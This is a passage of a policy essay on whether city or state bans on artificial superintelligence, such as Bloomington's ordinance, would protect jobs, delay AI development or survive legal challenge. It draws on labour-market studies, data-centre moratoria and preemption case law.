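Economists have measured what happens to a place when outside competition destroys its tradable jobs. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the rise in American imports from China between 1990 and 2007. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. For each industry, they divided the national growth in Chinese imports among the zones according to each zone's share of the industry's workers at the start. By this measure, a zone full of furniture factories was much more exposed than one full of hospitals. American demand could also have caused some of the growth in imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part caused by China's growing competitiveness.

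For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The three economists attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period to this competition. The exposed zones also had higher unemployment, lower wages and larger government benefit payments. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they found that employment and incomes in these places were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports levelled off.

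A furniture town could not have protected its factories by banning Chinese furniture, because those factories sold to customers all over the country. AI used elsewhere could hurt a town's office jobs in the same way, and faster, because an AI service can reach customers without new factories or ships.

American furniture makers could not match Chinese wages, but a local accounting firm can buy the same AI as its competitors on the day it comes out. This difference makes a ban on AI look worse, because the ban denies local firms the most obvious way of keeping up. Using AI could save a firm, though it may not save many jobs, since the firm may need fewer people to keep up.

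### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The closest thing to an experiment took place in Italy in 2023. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The authority acted to protect privacy, not jobs, but because the order came without warning, economists could compare Italy with its neighbours before and after the order.

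*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft, tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that, among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50 percent in Italy over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.

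The two economists have since replaced that draft and no longer report a large drop. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian output. Less experienced programmers, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did slightly more without ChatGPT. About 23 percent of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised this by 1.9 percentage points, though the estimate is only weakly significant. There is stronger evidence that their work improved, since project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers resolved fewer of the problems users reported. One explanation in the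 paper is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, which novices were slow to notice.

Some Italians also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and in use of the Tor network, which does the same.

Investors expected the ban to hurt Italian companies with high exposure to ChatGPT. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these companies lost around 9 percent of their value during the ban relative to those with low exposure, using similar companies elsewhere in Europe as a control group. Smaller and newer companies suffered most. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, perhaps because the ban protected large, established companies from newer rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up.

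The same economists found that, during the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they used software that detects AI-written text and found that the analysts in Italy had also used less AI. Forecasting is tradable work, so an investor could read a forecast by an analyst in London instead.

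None of these studies counted jobs, and four weeks is too short for many clients to change suppliers or for employers to close offices. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT in early 2023 was also far less capable than the AI of 2026, so the finding that novices worked better without it is probably out of date. Still, the losses among small, exposed companies are what we would expect if x were greater than zero in the invented town.

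### Whether AI is displacing workers yet

A ban can only save jobs that AI would otherwise remove, and economists disagree about how many jobs AI has removed so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has some of the most detailed data. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

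The study found no widespread displacement of workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed of the five groups of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers reduced their young staff mostly by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

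Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both were included in the same model, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to near zero. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. According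 to the essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work does not explain why the losses are concentrated where AI replaces tasks. One team counts employees and the other looks at who gets hired, so both could be partly right. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people somewhat, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

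Other counts of jobs lost to AI are inconclusive. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 120,136 planned job cuts between January and September 2026, about 21 percent of all the cuts they announced, though employers may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 job cuts at American companies to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). That is a small number in a country with about 160 million workers. The same article cites an OECD survey in which employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to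 have cut them. Goldman nevertheless expects AI to displace around 9 percent of American workers over a decade.

How well a local ban can protect jobs depends largely on which jobs are at risk. Lambert and Schindler, whom Fortune (2026) quotes, write that exposure to AI and to remote work "fall on largely the same occupations", such as software development and accounting. Work that can be done from home can often be done from another state. The jobs that AI seems most likely to remove are therefore mostly ones that people elsewhere could do, and a local ban protects those least. A town might also struggle to tell whether its ban was working, because layoff counts don't include young people who were never hired.

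### Labour law as an alternative

A ban on ASI forbids a technology, whereas labour law controls how employers treat their workers. In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer with staff in California cannot escape such a rule by running its software in Texas, because it would have to move the jobs as well.

The protection is narrow, though. A rule about who makes the decision does not stop a human manager from replacing a whole department with AI. It also does not help the young applicants in the ADP data, who were not hired in the first place, or workers whose employer goes out of business because a competitor elsewhere used AI.

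Help for people who have already lost their jobs avoids some of these problems, because it does not depend on where the AI was. An October study by the Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei suggests that these people need it. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports that he used an official American survey to analyse more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey does not record whether AI was responsible, so he scored each case by the occupation's exposure to AI, the industry's use of it and whether the employer had abolished the position. He treated the top 30 percent as probably displaced by AI. Since 2025, this group has taken about a month longer than others to find work and been about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. Mei could only guess at the cause of any one layoff, but he found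 no significant difference between the groups before 2023, which makes AI a more plausible explanation.

A state could respond with retraining or longer unemployment benefits, whether or not the lost job was tradable. According to IBTimes UK, an earlier Goldman study found that retraining can help but does not guarantee another job.

### What a ban could cost Bloomington

Some critics say the ban would also drive away investment. People on social media warned that it could leave the city and Indiana University "in the dust", according to Indiana Public Media. When Thomson vetoed it, she said she wanted to support Bloomington's "research and innovation economy". John Fernandez, the former mayor who wrote to Rollo about the 2023 resolution, worked for The Mill, a local centre for start-ups. In his email, quoted by the B Square Bulletin, he explained that The Mill was trying to use talent and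 research from the university's Luddy School to bring economic development to the city.

The university has a lot at stake because its Bloomington campus has invested heavily in AI research. Italian share prices also give the critics some support. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the value of exposed companies in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors may have remained nervous about future regulation. A short ban may therefore do lasting damage to a place's reputation.

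But Italy cut off a product that companies were already using, whereas Bloomington's ordinance would forbid one that nobody can yet buy. The city would not have to enforce the ordinance, which does not cover research or development, so a university laboratory could carry on as before. Neither Thomson nor the critics in Indiana Public Media's reports named a company, grant or researcher that the ordinance had driven away. The direct economic cost today would be close to zero. A company choosing between Bloomington and another town might still take the vote as a sign of stricter rules to come. That is plausible, especially for an AI start-up, but nobody has measured the effect.

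Bloomington's ban could not protect anyone's job until someone built an ASI, and at that point keeping the ban would cost the city much more. Local firms would have to compete without the most productive tool in the world, and many would have good reason to leave.

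## Where superintelligence could be built, and whether the work would move

The arguments about deaths and jobs both depend on the assumption that people outside the place with the ban would continue the work. This is almost certainly true for Bloomington, because nobody there was building ASI. It is less certain for a place that trains AI models or makes the chips, because outsiders might lack the staff, electricity or machines to take over.

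### Where the developers, data centres and chip makers are

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google and Meta have theirs in smaller cities to the south, where a San Francisco ordinance would not apply. Google also does much of its AI research in London. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, has its headquarters in Texas. The strongest Chinese developers are in Hangzhou (Alibaba and DeepSeek) and Beijing (Moonshot and Z.ai). They show no sign of stopping, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai released at least eight models in the first four months of 2026, according to a table from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

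The largest data centres are all outside California, far from the companies' offices there. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much electricity each site can supply to its computers. In November the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, came first with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. It may be the largest AI data centre in the world, and it is in the same state as Bloomington. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. The five sites with the largest planned capacity are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

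About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, which is enough to change the order of the top three. The map is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

The same collection ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity rather than power, and lists Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that capacity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site had about Horinger's capacity a little over two years ago. Chinese developers can combine several sites or rent computers abroad, so this comparison probably exaggerates their disadvantage.

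Chip-making is far more concentrated. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used for AI, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC has its headquarters and main research centre in Hsinchu, large plants in other Taiwanese cities such as Tainan, and a newer one in Arizona. It prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light machines made only by ASML, a company based in the small Dutch town of Veldhoven.

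### The same ban in six places

Suppose each of six places legally banned both the development and deployment of superintelligence, and everyone obeyed. An ordinary ban would not affect TSMC in Hsinchu or ASML in Veldhoven, because neither company trains frontier AI. For those two places, suppose the law also forbade supplying chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone who might use them for superintelligence.

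| Place | What the ban would stop | Who or what could carry on | Likely delay to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomington | No frontier development | Every frontier developer | None |
| San Francisco | Work at OpenAI's and Anthropic's headquarters | Google, Meta, SpaceX, Chinese developers, and the two companies from an office outside the city | Weeks, perhaps months |
| California | Work at the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | SpaceX in Texas, Google's staff in London, Chinese developers | Some months, if the companies do not move |
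| Memphis | Training at SpaceX's Colossus sites | Developers with data centres elsewhere | Little |
| Hsinchu | TSMC's research and its local plants | TSMC's other plants, and chips already in use | Possibly years, but only gradually |
| Veldhoven | Assembly of new extreme ultraviolet machines | Machines already in chip factories | Little at first, possibly years later |

The last column is a judgement. Veldhoven, a town smaller than Bloomington, could in principle do more to delay ASI than California, because nobody else can make ASML's machines. But a halt in Hsinchu or Veldhoven would take effect slowly. Companies would go on training models on existing chips and making chips with existing machines, although those machines need parts and engineers from ASML. The halt would limit how fast the industry's computing capacity grew, which might not matter much if ASI is only a year away. It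 is also much less likely than the Bloomington vote, because both places depend heavily on the companies it would affect.

Closing a single data centre would do little to slow the industry. If Indiana shut down New Carlisle, the largest remaining site would be only about 9 percent smaller. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months, and at that rate the industry would make up the difference in about six weeks. Anthropic would be set back much longer, but its competitors would not.

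### What moves quickly and what moves slowly

A model's weights are the easiest thing to move. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI. At one byte each, they would fill about a terabyte, which a commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in under 15 minutes.

A company can change its legal seat almost as easily. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Staff are harder to move. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto, California, to Austin, Texas, in 2021, but two years later it opened a global engineering headquarters back in Palo Alto, presumably because so many engineers live nearby. If San Francisco banned the work, staff could commute to an office in Oakland, but a statewide ban would force them to choose between leaving California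 and leaving their jobs.

A developer can also move to another data centre by renting one. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, and Anthropic as its user. A San Francisco company therefore runs its models on a competitor's computers in Tennessee. But if a large site closed, its users would have to outbid others for the remaining capacity. A frontier developer could probably do so, because training its next model is worth more to it than most other customers' work is to them.

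New data centres take longer. Epoch AI reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies can sometimes work much faster. xAI said it built the first part of Colossus 1 in an empty factory in 122 days. Electricity is often the main obstacle, since a site that needs as much power as a city may have to wait for new power lines or buy its own generators. Chip factories take even longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, though it had the money, the designs and experienced engineers from Taiwan.

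A ban on development in San Francisco would therefore mainly affect things that can be moved within weeks. Memphis has something that is hard to move, but other developers have substitutes for it.

### How much time a ban would buy

Suppose that when a ban begins, the barred developers are R months away from building an ASI, and everyone else is L months behind them. Without the ban, ASI arrives in R months. If the barred developers stop for good and the others keep their pace, it arrives in R + L months, so

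delay = (R + L) − R = L

Because R cancels out, on these assumptions the ban delays ASI by the same amount whether ASI is two years away or twenty. This model is cruder than the earlier probability model because it assumes that whoever leads today would also finish first, but researchers have tried to measure its main input.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points. It compares those 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same gap can therefore look like four months or eight, depending on how one converts points into time. Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight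 model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier.

The leading open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, so the four-month figure is a fair first guess at how far China is behind. More recent estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The same page describes open models as getting closer to the best closed ones, but its general estimates of the gap rose from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

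All of these figures may be too low. They compare released models, and a leading company may have a much better one that it uses only internally. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of L for a ban that stopped every American developer. For a single state or city, L is the lag of the best developer outside it, who might be just across the boundary. In Epoch AI's table, Google's best model at the end of May had a score that OpenAI had passed less than three months earlier. Google had also briefly led in February. If San Francisco alone had stopped OpenAI and Anthropic that spring, the delay would have been at most three months. For California, the closest developer outside the state might be SpaceX, so L is probably shorter than China's lag.

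Relocation can shorten the delay further. If the barred developers lose r months to the move and then carry on as before, ASI is delayed by r or by their lead, L, whichever is smaller. If a company with a seven-month lead moved its staff to Nevada in three months, the delay would be three months instead of seven.

The delay could also be much longer than L, because followers learn from leaders, sometimes by training their own models on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with its models. After a ban, followers could still use what the leaders had already revealed, so they might catch up to the point where the leaders stopped at their usual pace. From there, they would have to find their own way. If they then progressed at a fraction s of their old pace, the rest of the journey would take R/s months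 instead of R, and

delay = L + R/s − R

The table applies this to an ASI that is two years away (R = 24). The figures for s are invented.

| What happens after the ban | Delay if L = 4 months | Delay if L = 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The barred developers stop and the others keep their pace | 4 months | 7 months |
| The barred developers resume elsewhere after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
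| The barred developers stop, and the others slow to three-quarters of their pace once they have caught up | 12 months | 15 months |
| The barred developers stop, and the others speed up by a quarter once they have caught up | ASI comes about a month sooner | 2 months |

The last row could happen if the barred companies' customers, chips and researchers all went to their rivals.

There is some indirect evidence that followers would slow down. If Chinese developers really have much less computing power yet stay only a few months behind, they either use it far more efficiently or get many of their methods from the leaders, and probably both. If they do copy the leaders, a ban on the leaders would delay everyone by more than L. The length of the delay depends heavily on how much they copy, which nobody has measured.

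### Local limits on data centres

No city or state has yet stopped a frontier developer from training a model, so there is no direct evidence about whether the work would move. Several have stopped companies from building data centres.

Seattle's city council voted 9–0 in June 2026 to freeze new data centres that use more than about 20 MW. The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* reports that the freeze lasts a year and that the council can extend it by six months. Four companies had proposed five sites with a combined maximum demand of 369 MW, about a third of what Seattle uses on an average day and of New Carlisle's capacity. The 30 smaller data centres already in the city can keep running.

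The five projects may have stopped for reasons other than the freeze. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that two of the companies dropped their plans before the vote, while residents were sending the city tens of thousands of letters. The campaigners hoped that nearby Burien and Renton would pass their own moratoria. Otherwise, a company turned away by Seattle could look for a site in the suburbs.

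Denver's one-year moratorium, which expires in May 2027, stopped even less at first. It exempts data centres that already have permits, including the 600,000-square-foot project that had provoked the protests. Denverite reports that one council member told colleagues it was an ideal time for a pause because no other proposals were coming. Another, Sarah Parady, wanted a permanent ban and said that stopping massive data centres "might cut off the hypercharged growth of AI", which would be fine with her. Her aim is close to Rollo's in Bloomington, but Denver had no pending proposals for the moratorium to block.

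In Minneapolis, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the council's new zoning rules for data centres, calling them "a de facto ban". He said the city needed the tax revenue for its social programmes. The council voted 7–5 to override him but needed nine votes, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*.

New York has gone furthest among the states described here. In June its legislature passed a bill that would impose a moratorium on data centres of 20 MW or more and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and instead issued an executive order in July that pauses projects of 50 MW or more for a year while the state studies their effects. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the state had 30 applications pending, and Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor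 Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the governor's order to the bill, so these companies probably do not expect the order to harm them much.

As of 23 November, Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the moratorium bill and had until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

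A small town may have stopped more computing capacity than any of these cities. East Fishkill, which has about 30,000 people, passed a three-year moratorium in June, before a company could build a 1,000 MW data centre there. The project had been in the queue to connect to New York's grid, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). At full size it would have been comparable to New Carlisle. But companies often queue several possible sites and build on only some of them, so this data centre might not have been built even without the moratorium.

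Opposition does not always succeed. Saline, Michigan, did not want a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks anyway, Fortune (2026) reports.

### Whether the blocked projects moved

Several groups count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ widely. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give quarterly figures from Data Center Watch, which counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count from the firm Relae, which recorded 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The largest totals are in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations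 Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which draws on public records, local media and a survey of officials.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
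| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | January–September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap News considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost. The figure also leaves out some projects held up by statewide moratoria, including one in Texas. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Big technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on AI and data centres that year. A cancelled project's cost would have been spread over several years, so Heatmap's figure does not mean that opposition removed a third of that spending.

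None of these counts shows how many of the cancelled projects reappeared elsewhere, so they can't measure displacement. What developers had already spent gives a clue. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data centre industry, looked at American projects that protests had ended or endangered early in the year. Such cancellations typically come while the developer is still acquiring land or seeking permission, and in the cases it described nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure. A developer at that stage can take its money and plans to another county. But Asya Walters of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal says in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* that operators incur huge costs before they get permission. Both may be right, because land deals and engineering studies are expensive but are a small part of a $10 billion project.

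Total construction has not slowed. American spending on data centre buildings reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 94 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). Growth has accelerated since the spring, when opposition was already widespread. Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* calculates that spending was 36 percent higher than a year before in May and 73 percent higher in August. These Census Bureau figures exclude servers, which cost far more than the buildings, and some of the increase reflects higher building costs. Richter's *No Inflection Point Yet* (2026), a commentary on the September data, concludes that local resistance has delayed particular projects without slowing overall growth.

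That conclusion is sound for 2026 but may not last. Companies spend money on construction after they get permission, so the October figure mostly reflects decisions local governments made months or years ago. Contractor Magazine's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October* reports that Anirban Basu, chief economist of a builders' association, expects approved projects to sustain the boom "at least for the next few quarters". If the cancellations of 2026 reduce the total, the effect should appear in 2027 or 2028.

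For now, developers have plenty of other places to build. Jefferson Public Radio counts more than 300 cities, towns and counties with bans or moratoria, which is less than 1 percent of America's roughly 39,000 local governments. The bans presumably cover a larger share of suitable sites, because few places can supply hundreds of megawatts. At least 15 more states were considering a ban or moratorium in October, according to WXXI News. Abroad, The News International reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centres and that Denmark has approved a law that could put data centres last in line for electricity. Each refusal leaves developers with fewer sites that have enough power, so the next refusal matters more. But a freeze on new buildings would still let developers train an ASI in the data centres they already have, and they may need less compute for it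 as their methods improve.

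## What a city or state has the legal power to forbid

Cities can turn away data centres because states have given them power over land use, but they must follow a procedure to use it. When the Indianapolis council voted 23–1 to halt new data centres until the end of 2027, the moratorium still needed a development commission's approval, according to WIBC's *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*. Bloomington's ban on ASI did not regulate land use, so it had to rest on the city's general powers, which Mayor Thomson doubted were enough.

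A state has more legal power than a city. The table compares Bloomington's ordinance, which forbids distributing or deploying an ASI in the city, with a hypothetical California law against training one in the state. No court has ruled on either kind of law, so the table gives predictions based on older cases.

| Legal limit | Bloomington's ban on distribution | A California ban on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
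| Powers delegated by the state | Probably within them | Does not apply |
| State preemption | None known, but Indiana could add it | Does not apply |
| Federal preemption | No conflicting statute yet | No conflicting statute yet |
| Interstate commerce | Probably survives | Very probably survives |
| Foreign affairs | Little risk | Little risk, unless Congress acts |
| Free speech | Some risk, mainly over published weights | Low risk |
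| Vagueness | Serious risk | Depends on the definition |

California's law would have a stronger legal basis than Bloomington's. States have a general power to protect health and safety, while a city has only the powers its state gives it. California's law would also govern work done inside the state, whereas Bloomington's can apply to a company elsewhere once someone in the city opens the company's app.

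### What Indiana allows its cities to do

American courts traditionally assumed that a city had no power unless its state had clearly granted it. Indiana's Home Rule Act of 1980 reversed that assumption. An Indiana city has every power "necessary or desirable in the conduct of its affairs", unless the state constitution or a statute expressly denies it or grants it to another body. Courts must resolve doubts in the city's favour.

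Another Indiana statute lets cities regulate conduct that might endanger public health, safety or welfare. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ordinance as a preventive public safety measure, and the city's lawyers would want a judge to see it that way. A developer could argue that human extinction is not one of Bloomington's own affairs, but the residents' lives are also at stake, and the act requires judges to give the city the benefit of the doubt.

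The act also lists powers that cities do not have. They cannot regulate conduct that a state agency already regulates, but that matters here only if an Indiana agency starts to regulate ASI. For most ordinances, they cannot fine anyone more than $2,500 for a first violation or $7,500 for a later one, so the council could not have set a fine large enough to matter to OpenAI. RedState points out that a city also needs the legislature's express permission to hold an election, which would have been a problem for the repeal vote in the original draft.

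The Home Rule Act bars a city from making the law that governs civil actions between private persons. If the ordinance tried to create a new right to sue, a court would probably strike out that part, which weakens Rollo's hope that individuals could use the ban to seek an injunction. Someone already injured by an ASI could still cite the ordinance in an ordinary negligence suit, because Indiana courts accept the breach of a safety ordinance as evidence of negligence. This would help victims get compensation but would do much less to prevent harm.

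### How a state can overrule its cities

Even if Bloomington has the power to ban ASI today, Indiana's legislature could take that power away through preemption, the rule that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. A state can preempt a local law by saying so in a statute or by passing a statute that conflicts with it.

In 2014, a local group in Bloomington began working with city leaders to phase out plastic shopping bags, but state legislation ended the city's ban, according to Brackney's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*. John Hamilton, then the mayor, told Brackney that a state can be tempted "to make the city toe the line" when the two differ politically.

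The city has also won such a dispute. In 2017 the legislature blocked Bloomington, and no other city, from annexing nearby land, but the Indiana Supreme Court struck down the law in 2020 because the state constitution restricts laws that single out one place. Legislators who disliked the ASI ban could avoid this problem by prohibiting every city in Indiana from passing one.

In 2025, Texas passed a law that overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. A California law from the same year overrides local rules, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. So San Francisco probably could not ban OpenAI and Anthropic from developing superintelligence. Bloomington may be free to try such a ban, but it has no frontier developer.

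According to Indiana Public Media, Rollo argues that Bloomington can set its own rules because neither Indiana nor Congress has a law on superintelligence. This argument is sound as far as preemption is concerned, since a city can't conflict with a law that doesn't exist, and under home rule a gap in state law favours the city. But constitutional limits on local laws apply even where there is no state or federal legislation, and the gap would close as soon as the legislature acted.

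### Federal preemption and two city bans

Federal law overrides state and local law under the Constitution. Congress can override state law explicitly, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. A court will also strike down a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Congress has passed no statute on whether anyone may build an ASI, so there is little federal law for a local ban to conflict with. A developer might argue that the federal government has deliberately left AI unregulated. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about boats. The Coast Guard had studied whether to require propeller guards and decided against it, but the court held unanimously that this decision did not stop a widower from suing the manufacturer under state law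 for not installing one.

The closest precedent for a city is *Arthur D. Little v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). Arthur D. Little, a research and consulting company, tested chemical warfare agents under Defense Department contracts at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1984 the city's health commissioner prohibited anyone from testing, storing, transporting or disposing of such agents in the city. The company argued that the rule was unreasonable and interfered with national defence. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the rule because the chemicals could kill people in a densely populated area if they escaped, and because federal law did not override the rule.

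Oakland, California, went further in 1988, when its voters approved a nuclear-free ordinance that forbade work on nuclear weapons in the city and restricted the movement of nuclear materials through it. The federal government, which had military bases and an Energy Department office there, sued. In *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990), a federal district judge struck the ordinance down because it interfered with national defence and with federal control of nuclear energy. Oakland later adopted a narrower ordinance that focuses on the city's own contracts.

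Both cities objected to weapons work, but Cambridge's rule dealt with a danger to the people living around one laboratory, while Oakland's ordinance obstructed the federal government on a subject Congress had regulated in detail since the 1940s. Bloomington, like Cambridge, claims to protect its residents, and AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. But the Cambridge commissioner was dealing with known poisons in a specific building. Bloomington would have to persuade a judge that a product nobody has built endangers the city, and that keeping it out of local offices would reduce the danger.

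The imagined California law is closer to the Cambridge rule, because it would forbid dangerous work where people do it. *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) also supports the California law. A company wanted to mine what may be the largest uranium deposit in the United States, but Virginia bans uranium mining. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 6–3, because Congress had regulated the later handling of uranium and had left mining on private land to the states. A state can therefore forbid an activity on its own territory even when the country as a whole might want what it produces.

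The Oakland case would matter more if the military decided to build an ASI. Neither California nor Bloomington could forbid the federal government from doing its own work. The Cambridge case suggests that a ban might still bind a private contractor, though a federal court might be less willing than a state court to let a city delay a defence project.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

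The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter national standard. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for sparing AI companies from "cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

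The order does not itself cancel any state law. A president can direct federal agencies, but displacing state law generally takes an act of Congress, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The order therefore threatens California or Bloomington through the lawsuits and the lost grants.

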